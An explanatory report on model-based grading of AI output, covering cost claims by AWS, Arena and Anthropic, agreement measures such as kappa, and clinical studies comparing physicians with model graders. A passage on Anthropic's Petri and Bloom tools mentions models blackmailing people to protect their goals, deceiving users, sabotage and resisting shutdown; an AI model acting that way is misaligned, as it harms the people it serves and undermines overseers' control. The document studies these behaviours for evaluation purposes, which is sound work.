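# Replacing Human Evaluation of AI with Model-Based Grading: What It Saves and What Continuous Evaluation Loses

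## How people and models grade AI output, and what makes evaluation continuous

In model-based grading, one AI model scores or compares another model's outputs. Researchers usually call the grading model an "LLM judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge", though "model grader" is plainer. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Until 2023, people did most of the grading of open-ended text. Developers have since handed much of it to models because people are slow and expensive, and because developers now want grades far more often than people could supply them.

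Code can mark a multiple-choice question, but a reply to an angry customer has no answer key, and two good replies may share hardly any phrases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that older automatic measures, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, are no help with open-ended questions like this. Multiple-choice tests can also miss large differences between models. In their data, LLaMA-13B, a raw language model, and Alpaca-13B, the same model after training on instructions, scored 47.0 and 48.1 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but 2.61 and 4.53 out of 10 on open-ended questions graded by GPT-4.

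### One reply, graded twice

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop for the second time about a kettle that arrived broken. The shop's AI agent looks up the refund policy, apologizes for any inconvenience, and promises the money within five days, although the policy allows ten. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains a sample test for a similar refund case. The test's rubric, or written grading criteria, has three lines: the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on what the policy lookup returned.

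A human rater gets the rubric, the policy and the transcript, which is the full record of the exchange, including the agent's tool calls. She easily passes the clarity line. She hesitates over empathy, because the apology is a stock phrase and the rubric has no rule for stock phrases, but she passes it. Then she notices the mismatch between five days and ten, fails the third line and writes a note explaining why.

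Human raters have to be screened and paid. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers a 25-question qualification test and kept 16 of the 34 who took it. They later used agreement with GPT-4 as a further check, dropping a worker whose choices matched the model's only about half the time. Zheng and colleagues paid raters $20 for 20 questions, or roughly $35 an hour, which implies a little under two minutes per question.

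When a model does the grading, a program pastes the same rubric, policy and transcript into a prompt that asks for a brief explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format, which a second program extracts. Zheng and colleagues gave people and models almost the same instructions, including a request to ignore the length of the answers. The stock apology is as much of a problem for the model as it was for the human rater, but the model has no supervisor to ask and may give a different verdict on a second run. Anthropic recommends using a separate grader for each criterion, allowing it to return "Unknown", and comparing its verdicts closely with those of human experts before relying on them. The answers that both people and the model have scored form the calibration set.

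Neither route establishes whether the shop sent the money, which is what the customer cares about most. An agent can write that it has issued a refund when the database shows none, but code can check the database. Anthropic's sample test pairs its rubric with checks that the ticket is closed, the refund went through, the agent verified the customer's identity, and the amount was no more than $100. These checks resemble unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of software and compare the result with an expected value. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle. One such check at Anthropic rejected 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991.

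Google's *Run evaluations*, a guide for web developers, separates rule-based tests from "extended" tests. Rule-based tests use 10 to 30 fixed inputs and should pass every time. Extended tests use a model grader for subjective matters, such as whether a motto suits the brand. They are slower and cost more than rule-based tests, although a model grader is still cheaper than a person.

### Scores, comparisons and pass marks

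The kettle example used pass/fail checks. A grader can also score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or compare two answers and either pick the better one or declare a tie.

Scoring scales well because each answer needs grading only once, but it is hard to define what a score of 7 means. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores can miss small differences and would probably change more than comparisons if the grading model changed. Side-by-side comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six systems to 1,225 for fifty. Dubois and colleagues avoided this by comparing every system with one fixed reference model and reporting the win rate, the percentage of questions on which graders preferred the new system's answer.

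Pass/fail grading loses detail, but it forces someone to decide in advance what counts as good enough. hamel.dev's practitioner guide *AI Evals* recommends it over ratings from 1 to 5. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* is more permissive. It endorses comparison, classification or scoring, as long as the criteria are specific, on the grounds that language models are better at distinguishing between options than at open-ended generation.

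### Agreement, correlation and kappa

The usual way to check a model grader's quality is to compare its verdicts with human ones. The literature uses several measures for this, and they can give very different impressions of the same grader.

Agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A grader that gives every answer exactly one point more than the human rater has a correlation of 1 with that rater but an exact agreement of 0. The extra point doesn't matter for ranking systems, but if the shop blocks every reply below 6, replies that the human rater scored 5 will get through.

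Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned verdicts at random, at its own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose human raters call 90 of 100 replies from the shop's agent good and 10 bad. A useless grader that passes all 100 agrees with the raters on the 90 good ones, so pₒ is 0.90. The chance that both pass a reply is 0.90 × 1.00, and the chance that both fail it is 0.10 × 0, so pₑ is also 0.90 and kappa is 0. A second grader makes mistakes but can distinguish good replies from bad. It wrongly fails 8 of the good replies and correctly fails 8 of the bad ones, so its agreement is also 90%. It passes 84 replies, so pₑ is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16, or 0.772,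 and kappa is 0.56.

| | Good replies passed (of 90) | Bad replies caught (of 10) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Discriminates, with errors | 82 | 8 | 90% | 0.56 |

Most AI products that reach customers similarly give far more good answers than bad ones, so 90% agreement means little unless we know how many of the answers were good. Kappa, however, does not show which way a grader errs. The third column of the table is often the most useful.

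### The two papers of 2023

Several groups had tried model graders by early 2023, but Zheng and colleagues thought nobody had yet studied the method systematically. They built MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to do so. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. For MT-Bench, the researchers also recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who cast around 3,000 votes on the answers of six models.

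GPT-4, comparing answers in pairs, agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. There are good reasons to discount GPT-4's apparent advantage over a second human rater. The figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. On the first-turn questions, these exclusions reduce the GPT-4 comparison from 1,343 votes to 859. With those cases included, agreement falls to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% between people, where random voting would give 33%. A kappa-style correction for chance agreement, using the paper's chance figures, turns the 85% into 0.70 and the 66% into about 0.49.

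The comparison with people also favors the model, according to the paper's appendix. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees. A model that votes A agrees with two of the three raters, so siding with the majority is enough to beat the human agreement rate.

Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when one model was much better than the other. A developer who compares this week's version with last week's is usually at the 70% end.

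Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human raters in training experiments, so they assembled 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models with various prompts. The pool matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, against 66% for a person whose vote wasn't counted in that majority. The cost of 1,000 comparisons fell from $300 to $12, a 25-fold drop. (The abstract's figure of 50 times is for a deliberately noisier pool, in which coin flips replaced half the verdicts at no cost.) The 96% saving on the ratings themselves is close to the "up to 98%" that companies now claim. The simulated raters ranked training methods almost the same way people did, with a correlation of 0.98, but the win rates differed. ChatGPT's was 52.9% with human raters and 61.4% with simulated ones.

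*FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training better graders, credits MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena with establishing evaluation protocols that scale.

Zheng and colleagues also reported most of the faults that people still argue about. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of similar quality, and showed the graders each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. The remedy is to grade both orders and count a win only if it holds in both, which doubles the cost of grading.

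One study tested for length bias by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. People also show some length bias. Dubois and colleagues found that human raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%.

The evidence for self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own, and Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion. They also found that GPT-4 endorsed a wrong total of $295 when grading a maths problem about books, though it reached the correct total of $280 when asked to solve the problem separately. On ten maths questions, each graded with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted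 a wrong answer 14 times out of 20, but only 3 times out of 20 when given a reference solution.

Those models are obsolete, so the exact rates are out of date, but newer graders still make similar kinds of error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running graders from a 2026 model family on contracts and code. One grader gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that would exhaust its memory under load, while the human expert gave it 1. Another failed an agent for overlooking a stray semicolon, although the agent had correctly flagged an illegal three-year term in the same clause. A third rejected sound reasoning because it lacked an expected phrase. Asking for the reasons before the score, with the rubric unchanged, raised exact matches with the reference scores from 43% to 52%. This is one engineer's field report on suites of 9 to 100 cases, and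 in the scoring experiment people had supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 code directories. Despite the graders' errors, Wahi regards them as the only scalable option for judging meaning.

### What makes evaluation continuous

Pre-release review happens once for each version. The team freezes the version, collects its outputs, and has people read them for days or weeks before somebody signs off.

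New model versions, code changes and live traffic trigger continuous evaluation, rather than a set date. If the shop's supplier updates the model behind the agent, the tests run. If a programmer rewords the agent's prompt, they run again before the change goes in. After launch, a grader scores a share of the real conversations as they arrive. The large vendors describe similar arrangements. OpenAI tells developers to run evaluations on every change, watch the application for new kinds of case and add them to the test set. Anthropic runs automated tests on each agent change and model upgrade, and monitors production after launch. Microsoft, which sells a platform for the purpose, says evaluation "has to be continuous, not episodic", and wants the same grader definitions used in development and production so that the results are comparable. Its documentation still includes the older kind of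 review, with simulated attacks before deployment, preferably with people involved.

Continuous evaluation relies on model graders because it requires so many grades. If the shop has 500 test conversations and its programmers merge 20 changes a day, it needs 10,000 grades daily. At AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices, these would cost $3,000 a day from people and $120 from models. At just under two minutes per grade, people would need more than 280 hours to grade each day's conversations. Live traffic can be larger still, and even Microsoft (2026), a vendor of evaluation tools, calls grading every production record wasteful and offers a tool that selects a sample. Live conversations also have no known right answer, which Anthropic lists as a weakness of production monitoring, so the model's grade is often the only one available.

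A developer who works this way faces three risks. Scores reported under the same name may stop being comparable over time because the test, the grading model or its prompt has changed. The system may get better at scoring well with the grader without getting better at the task, since developers adjust it until the score goes up. And people may stop reading the transcripts, so nobody would notice a fault that the rubric does not cover.

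## Company claims of weeks and money saved, and the full bill

Most published claims about what model graders save come from companies that sell AI models or evaluation services. These companies tend to treat four separate savings as one. A model may make each grade cheaper, shorten the wait for human raters, reduce the work of building a test, or help a team decide sooner whether to release. A large saving on one can come without any saving on the other three.

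### Cheaper grades

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, sells model grading as part of Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several developers. AWS announced the feature in *Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation now includes LLM-as-a-judge (Preview)* (2024), promising to save weeks of time at a much lower cost than "full human-based evaluations". In February 2025, AWS's *LLM-as-a-judge on Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation* claimed "up to 98% cost savings" and a drop in evaluation time "from weeks to hours". A month later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation LLM-as-a-judge is now generally available* (2025) again claimed "lower cost" and "saving weeks of time", but gave no percentage or baseline.

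AWS did not give the price of a human rating in its comparison, the number of answers people had graded, or the reason they needed weeks. The 98% figure is also a best case, since AWS wrote "up to". The February post left the "scientific validation", including any comparison with human judgments, to a later post. Its code for a correlation analysis correlates the scores of two tested models with each other. A high result means that the grader scored the two models' answers similarly, but it doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the scores. In the sample comparison, Claude 3 Haiku grades its own answers and those of Amazon's Nova Micro.

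Even so, a 98% saving on the price of one grade is believable. Dubois and colleagues had already saved 96% in 2023, and the saving works out to 98.7% at the prices in the worked example below.

The "weeks to hours" claim is harder to interpret. At two minutes each, 1,000 ratings take about 33 hours of work, which ten raters could finish in an afternoon. If a rating job takes weeks, most of that time is probably spent finding raters, testing them and waiting for them to be free. A company that already has trained raters available would save far less time than one starting from nothing.

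### The wait for raters

Arena, the company that grew out of the Chatbot Arena website, has made the clearest claim about time saved. A new model has to collect votes from visitors before its place on Arena's leaderboards is reliable. In July 2026 the company launched AutoEval, which uses votes from a model until enough visitors have voted. Arena says AutoEval produces a ranking "in under an hour, not days".

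AutoEval takes prompts that visitors have already sent and another model has answered, and has the new model answer them too. A reward model, trained to predict what people will prefer, scores every answer. AutoEval converts the difference between the two scores for each prompt into a fractional vote. Equal scores split the vote evenly, and a wide gap gives nearly all of it to the higher-scoring answer. Arena then combines these votes with the human votes for other models and applies its usual ranking method.

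Unlike AWS, Arena reported a test of its grader. It trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released after that. The ranking correlated with the one from live votes at above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points on Arena's scale, and every time when the gap exceeded 15.

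Arena gave no accuracy for gaps of 5 to 10 points, and it considers models within 5 points of each other indistinguishable even with live votes. For a developer choosing between two close candidates, accuracy by gap size is more useful than the 0.98 ranking correlation, because a list that runs from weak models to strong ones can easily produce a high correlation.

That hour also doesn't include the years of voting that made the reward model possible. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes from users of its site. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes the free site as the data source for a paid business in which AI labs and other firms commission evaluations. Few developers have a comparable source of votes. Most would have to use a general-purpose model as the grader, and Arena claims that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately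 than graders such as GPT-5.

Arena also has to keep collecting human votes to retrain the reward model, because people's preferences shift and the differences between models get subtler. AutoEval gives Arena a first estimate sooner, but its scores carry a label until enough human votes arrive to validate them, and people still supply the final estimate.

### Building the test

Anthropic's tools Petri and Bloom automate much of the work that comes before grading. Both test for unwanted behavior, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown.

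Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models will blackmail people to protect their own goals. By hand, she has to devise a scenario, build a fictional company with its emails and software tools, run the models in it, read the transcripts and add up the results. With Petri, she writes an instruction describing the scenario. An "auditor" model then builds the setting, simulates the users and tools, and talks to the model under test. A grader scores the transcripts and picks out the most worrying ones for a person to review.

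Anthropic tried Petri with 111 such instructions on 14 models and claims that researchers can test a hypothesis with "only minutes of hands-on effort". That presumably excludes the time spent reading transcripts, because Anthropic also found Petri most valuable when researchers combined its scores with a careful reading of them.

Anthropic's Bloom tool measures how often a model shows one behavior. One model interprets the researcher's description of the behavior, and later stages generate scenarios, run them with the model under test, and grade the transcripts. Anthropic released Bloom with results from 16 models on four behaviors, including sabotage and encouraging users' delusions, and wrote that these evaluations "took only a few days to conceptualize, refine, and generate".

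*Bloom*, the tool's technical report (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), describes three suites of 100 conversations for each behavior and model, or 19,200 conversations in total. At the pace of the MT-Bench raters, just under two minutes per question, a person would need about 550 hours to grade that many items. The real figure would be higher, because some of Bloom's conversations run to five or fifteen turns.

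The baseline for "a few days" is vague. Gupta and colleagues list earlier benchmarks and call them limited in quantity, "high-effort to develop" or tied to specific prompts, but don't say how long any of them took to develop. Bloom also drew on earlier work. Its sabotage tests started from two example transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a set of 17 test environments, and its self-preservation tests started from a blackmail transcript from the *Agentic Misalignment* study.

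Bloom may not need such examples. The researchers instructed ten copies of Claude to behave oddly in ten different ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from ordinary Claude without example transcripts. The tenth was told to promote itself, but ordinary Claude did so about as much. The researchers published their configurations and transcripts, so outsiders can rerun the tests, but they cannot check how many days the work took.

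People still have to describe the behavior precisely and check sample conversations, which Gupta and colleagues call the most hands-on phase. They also have to check the grader. The team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 models' scores with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, GPT-5 had 0.47, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had 0.23. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Claude Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92.

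The researchers refined the grading prompts by studying the Claude models' mistakes, and they think this partly explains why those models did best. A team that switches to a different grading model should therefore expect to pay for more prompt work and more human labels. Bloom is also poorly suited to testing objective correctness, such as whether code works, because the grader may not be capable enough to tell.

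### Reaching a decision

According to Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evaluating agents, teams without automated tests face "weeks of testing" when a stronger model comes out, while competitors that have them can tune their prompts and upgrade "in days". Both periods run from the new model's release to its adoption.

The slower team in this comparison has no automated tests, so the claim is not about replacing human raters with a model. Automated tests also include unit tests and database checks, so a model grader may account for only part of the difference. Anthropic named no team and gave no timings for the claim. It also sells models, so it gains when customers upgrade quickly. I expect teams that write tests to be better organized in other ways too, which would speed up their upgrades with or without a model grader.

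Descript, which makes video-editing software, used to grade its editing agent's work by hand. By Anthropic's account, it now uses model graders, with criteria from its product team and periodic checks against human judgment. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, a talk at Anthropic's developer conference, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) described a Descript system that replays real user projects and reports quality, cost, speed, errors and token use in under six hours for each change of model. The summary of the talk gives no data and no earlier time for comparison.

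Descript's six-hour figure covers only the time until the measurements arrive. If quality and cost have both gone up, someone still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra cost. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has looked into the details of the test and read some transcripts, and that review also counts toward the time it takes to reach a decision.

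### The full bill

A price per grade covers only one part of what a team spends. The yearly bill for model grading, B, is roughly:

B = S + L·h + N·g + R·(q + g) + A·t·w

- S is the cost of setting up the test.
- L is the number of calibration labels, the human grades in the calibration set, and h is the price of each.
- N is the number of answers the model grades, at g each.
- R is the number of reruns. Each one costs q for a fresh answer from the system under test, plus g to grade it.
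- A is the number of false alarms, each of which takes t hours of staff time at an hourly wage of w.

The first answer from the system under test also costs money, but a team pays for it whether a person or a model grades it, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

In a head-to-head comparison, a human rating cost $9.17 and a model grading cost $0.122. A team that grades 1,000 answers a week needs 52,000 gradings a year. This example uses those prices and assumes the team spends $20,000 on set-up and buys 800 calibration labels, though the right number of labels depends on how closely the grader matches human ratings. It leaves out reruns and false alarms for now.

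| | People grade 52,000 answers | A model grades 52,000 answers | People grade 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | – | $20,000 | – |
| Human ratings | $476,840 | $7,336 | $18,340 |
| Model gradings | – | $6,344 | – |
| Total | $476,840 | $33,680 | $18,340 |
| Cost per graded answer | $9.17 | $0.65 | $9.17 |

Grading the 52,000 answers with the model costs 93% less than having people grade them. The model's gradings account for less than a fifth of that cost, and the 800 human labels cost more than all 52,000 gradings. Halving the price of a model grading would therefore cut the total by only about 9%. In a second year with no new set-up costs, the saving over human grading would rise to 97%.

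But few teams would have bought 52,000 human ratings. If this team would otherwise have bought 2,000, model grading costs it $15,340 more, though it gets 26 times as many gradings. At these prices, the model becomes cheaper only when it replaces about 3,000 human ratings a year, or 58 a week. Microsoft has conceded much the same, saying that continuous evaluation with people involved would be "prohibitively costly and nearly impossible." A company in that position has bought a new kind of monitoring, and the saving is measured against human ratings it would never have bought.

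The assumed $20,000 for set-up may be low. Anthropic reports that the team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, took three months to build its evaluation system. One engineer working full time for three months at $60 an hour would cost about $31,000. Anthropic also warns that automated tests need maintenance as the product and the models change, so costs may continue after the first year. The table leaves out the set-up costs of human grading, such as writing the rubric and screening raters.

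Reruns are common because AI systems give different answers to the same request. An agent that succeeds three times out of four has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so a team that cares about reliability has to run each test several times to measure it. Anthropic repeated every Bloom suite three times. Grading pairs in both orders to correct for position bias would add only $6,344 in the example and reduce the saving from 93% to 92%.

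False alarms can cost far more. The grader described earlier wrongly failed 8 of 90 good replies and caught 8 of 10 bad ones. At that rate, 52,000 answers would produce 4,160 false alarms a year, or 80 a week, and half of the answers it flagged would be good. If an employee paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each false alarm, the yearly total is $41,600, which is more than the rest of the bill combined and reduces the saving to 84%. Human raters make mistakes too, so the human bill also includes some of this cost.

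One false alarm can also take a skilled person much longer than ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found overly strict grading, ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after the team fixed the bugs and gave it a less restrictive set-up.

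### Why the bill grows

Cheap grading encourages more grading, and Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* (October 2026) gives a rare view of the resulting volume. The evaluation service in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, makes hundreds of thousands of grader calls a day. Over any two weeks, the prompts for those calls total billions of tokens, the units of text vendors charge for. At $9.17 each, even 200,000 human ratings a day would cost about $1.8 million daily.

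Grading costs more with each added criterion and each extra turn in a conversation. Elshafey, Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluate More, Spend Less* that the usual setup makes a separate call for each criterion and sends the whole transcript every time, so a transcript graded on six criteria goes through the model six times. In the yearly example, grading each answer six times at the same price would cost $38,064 instead of $6,344. The saving over human raters would fall to 86%, assuming a rater could apply all six criteria in one reading for the same $9.17.

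Microsoft has tried to reduce this cost in several ways. Vendors store the opening of a recently processed prompt and charge 50–90% less for that text when another prompt starts with it. Microsoft's grading prompts used to put the answer being graded near the top, before the criteria and examples, so almost nothing after it could qualify for the discount. Moving the fixed text to the top raised the discounted share of prompt tokens in its agent evaluations from under 1% to about 70% on a typical day. At the discounts Microsoft quotes, this should cut input costs by 35–63%.

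The order of a prompt's contents can affect a grader's verdicts, so Microsoft compared scores before and after the change. The scores matched on every row, but the published comparison covers only 38 rows across six graders. A change that altered one score in twenty could have gone unnoticed in a sample that small.

Output tokens cost four to six times as much as input tokens, and a more compact verdict format cut output tokens by roughly 30% on the models where Microsoft uses it. Elshafey and colleagues also had one call score five or six criteria together, which reduced input tokens by 61–71% and running time by 36–46% on samples of 100 rows. They found that the strongest graders kept stable quality on several important criteria, but they still recommend separate calls for criteria that are sensitive to the type of work. Combining criteria also goes against Anthropic's advice, so a team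 that does it to save money has to pay for more human labels to check that the combined verdicts remain reliable on its own data.

Microsoft also offers a grader that writes no explanation. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) presents a model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a fixed question, such as whether an agent followed a policy. This suits teams that need only a verdict and a measure of confidence, but a person investigating a false alarm would have no written reasons to start from.

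Falling AI prices might seem likely to solve the problem. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tested that idea on public benchmarks, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, and fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

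The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain, and t is time in years. β₂ measures how fast the price of a fixed score changes. A value of −1.6 means that the price falls to a fifth of its previous level each year. Among models that offered the best score for their price, that price fell by an estimated factor of about five a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and nearly twelve on a mathematics test. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the data were too limited to show whether the price fell.

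Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Newer models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the run costs ten times as much. Across all the models in the data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed level or went up, and some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

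These benchmarks have answer keys or unit tests, so the rising cost comes from running the system under test rather than from a model grader. This cost is q in the formula. A team pays it again with every rerun, and continuous evaluation requires many reruns.

The price of grading, g, could rise or fall. A team that needs only last year's grader quality should pay much less for it this year. A team that always grades with the newest model may see its costs rise as the benchmark costs did, although nobody has measured that directly. If g tripled, the bill in the yearly example would reach $46,368, still about a tenth of the bill for human grading. If g rose eighteenfold, the bill would reach $141,528, and the saving would shrink from 93% to 70%.

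Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish what their tests cost along with the scores. AWS did not publish those costs with its claim of 98% savings, nor did Anthropic with its claim that evaluations built with Bloom took only a few days.

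## Studies that put human raters and model graders side by side

Researchers at hospitals, universities and a few companies have published the comparison AWS left out, with people and models grading the same outputs. Several also reported cost or time, and in each case the models were far cheaper or faster. The quality results range from 93% agreement with physicians to models giving a different score from the human raters on more than half of the items.

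### Health advice in Rwanda

The human and model prices in the yearly bill above come from *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical advice in Rwanda. It used 524 questions that community health workers had written as if asking for clinical advice. AI models and local clinicians wrote about 3,000 answers. Six other Rwandan clinicians, with three to five years' experience, scored these from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm, fit with local conditions and demographic bias. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then met under a supervisor to settle any difference of more than one point. Five model graders used the same rubric, with four scored examples and an instruction to ignore length.

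A clinician earned $9.17 per answer graded, about 75 times the cost of Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model grader, which cost $0.118 per answer in English and $0.122 in Kinyarwanda, the national language. If anything, the clinician figure understates the cost of human grading, because the reference scores required two clinicians, a supervisor and a meeting.

A grader counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score lay within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude passed on four of the eleven criteria, MedGemma (a medical model from Google) on three, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 passed on two according to the paper's results and on one according to its discussion. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight of the eleven criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight.

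Even a grader that passes can match the clinicians' average while disagreeing with them on individual answers. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.22 between a grader and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two graders. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a clinician would agree with them.

These results weaken the case for combining graders into a jury. Claude alone was equivalent to the clinicians on four criteria, while a plain average of all five graders was equivalent on only one. A weighted jury was equivalent on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so it would probably do worse on new answers.

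No jury of these graders could have helped with demographic bias, because every grader gave virtually every answer a perfect score on that criterion, while the clinicians saw problems in some of the answers. A team that relied on these graders would get near-perfect bias scores however its system behaved. The graders did not make the same mistake on the related criterion of understanding the local context, so a team could not have predicted their failure on bias from their other scores.

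### Clinical summaries and the intraclass correlation

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, found much closer agreement between model graders and human raters on a different task: scoring AI summaries of a patient's earlier visits, written for the doctor about to see that patient. Physicians scored the summaries on nine attributes, such as accuracy and thoroughness, taking about 600 seconds per summary. OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary. On 40 test summaries, its scores and the physicians' had an intraclass correlation of 0.818. Some of the researchers work at Epic Systems, which sells medical records software.

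An intraclass correlation compares how much scores vary from item to item with how much raters disagree about the same item. The version in this study is:

ICC(3,k) = (MS_B − MS_E) / MS_B

MS_B measures the variation between items. MS_E measures the disagreement that remains after removing each rater's overall level. If two raters always put the items the same distance apart, MS_E is 0 and the result is 1. If the differences between items are no bigger than the disagreement, the result is 0.

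This version is kind to the grader in two ways. The k means that it describes the reliability of several raters' pooled scores, which is higher than that of one rater's. Here the "raters" were the median of seven physicians and the median of seven runs of o3-mini. If k is therefore two, the single-rater equivalent of 0.818 is about 0.69. (The seven runs also raise the cost from 5 cents to 35, which is still very little.)

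Like an ordinary correlation, the formula also doesn't measure whether one grader is more lenient than another. o3-mini tended to give the same score as the physicians or one point higher, so a hospital that used it to accept any summary scoring 4 or more could let through some that its physicians would score 3.

Croxford and colleagues also replaced one physician on the seven-member panel with o3-mini and saw no significant change in the panel's reliability. This is an easy test, though, because the other six members' ratings dilute any errors the model makes. On a second task, with 31 summaries of patients' diagnoses from another hospital's records, the correlation fell to 0.710.

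Letting several graders discuss their scores did not raise the correlation either, and the best such group reached 0.768. For one summary, the physicians' median score for organization was 3. Working alone, o3-mini also gave 3, after detecting an event out of order. In the group, two copies of the same model each gave 5, and the coordinating model accepted that score because the two matched.

### Which decisions change

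In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of an expert panel's decisions would change if a hospital replaced the panel with a model grader. They used German documents from a university hospital that experts had already rated. They chose six open-weight models as graders, which a hospital can run on its own machines, because European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside servers. The grading took about 61 hours of processor time in total. They did not estimate the cost of the experts' work.

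For each format, the researchers took a grader that had matched the experts well and put it in the panel's place.

| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category scores, mostly 1 to 5 | Summaries of medical reports and nursing notes | Different score on 57.2% of decisions | 48.5–64.8% |
| Choice between two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries | Different winner in 41.7% of comparisons | 26.9–58.4% |
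| Error detection | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Grader misses 10.2% of major or critical errors | 5–18% |

These figures look far worse than the usual agreement statistics, partly because those statistics give credit for near misses. For the five-point scores, Pakull and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, a relative of kappa, with quadratic weights. A miss of d points gets a credit of 1 − (d/4)², so a one-point miss gets 0.94. A grader that scored every summary exactly one point too high would get every score wrong but still have 94% weighted agreement before the correction for chance.

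This largely explains why the two papers on clinical summaries reach opposite conclusions. Both used versions of the same scoring instrument. Croxford and colleagues reported an AC2 of 0.826 for o3-mini, the grader they recommend. In the German study, the graders' overall AC2 values ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 on the report summaries, so some of them did as well as o3-mini.

The 57.2% should be read alongside the disagreement among experts. The human benchmark for average error on the report summaries was about half a point, so replacing the panel with a single expert would also have changed some scores. Unlike the experts' differences, the grader's errors mostly ran in one direction. On the report summaries, the share of items it overrated exceeded the share it underrated by 96 percentage points for succinctness and 64 for accuracy, though it underrated thoroughness. A hospital that trusted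 these scores would think its summaries were more accurate than its own doctors judged them to be.

Replacing the experts with the grader also shifted the pairwise results toward AI. Each pair contained a discharge summary by a person and one by an AI model. The experts preferred the human summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the AI summary in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The grader never declared a tie and chose the AI summary in 33.7% of comparisons. Pakull and colleagues think the graders all favor the surface features of AI writing. Self-preference is not the main explanation, because some of the other graders favored the AI summaries more than the model that wrote them did. Position bias also persisted, with between 17% and 34% of verdicts flipping, depending on the model, when the two summaries changed places.

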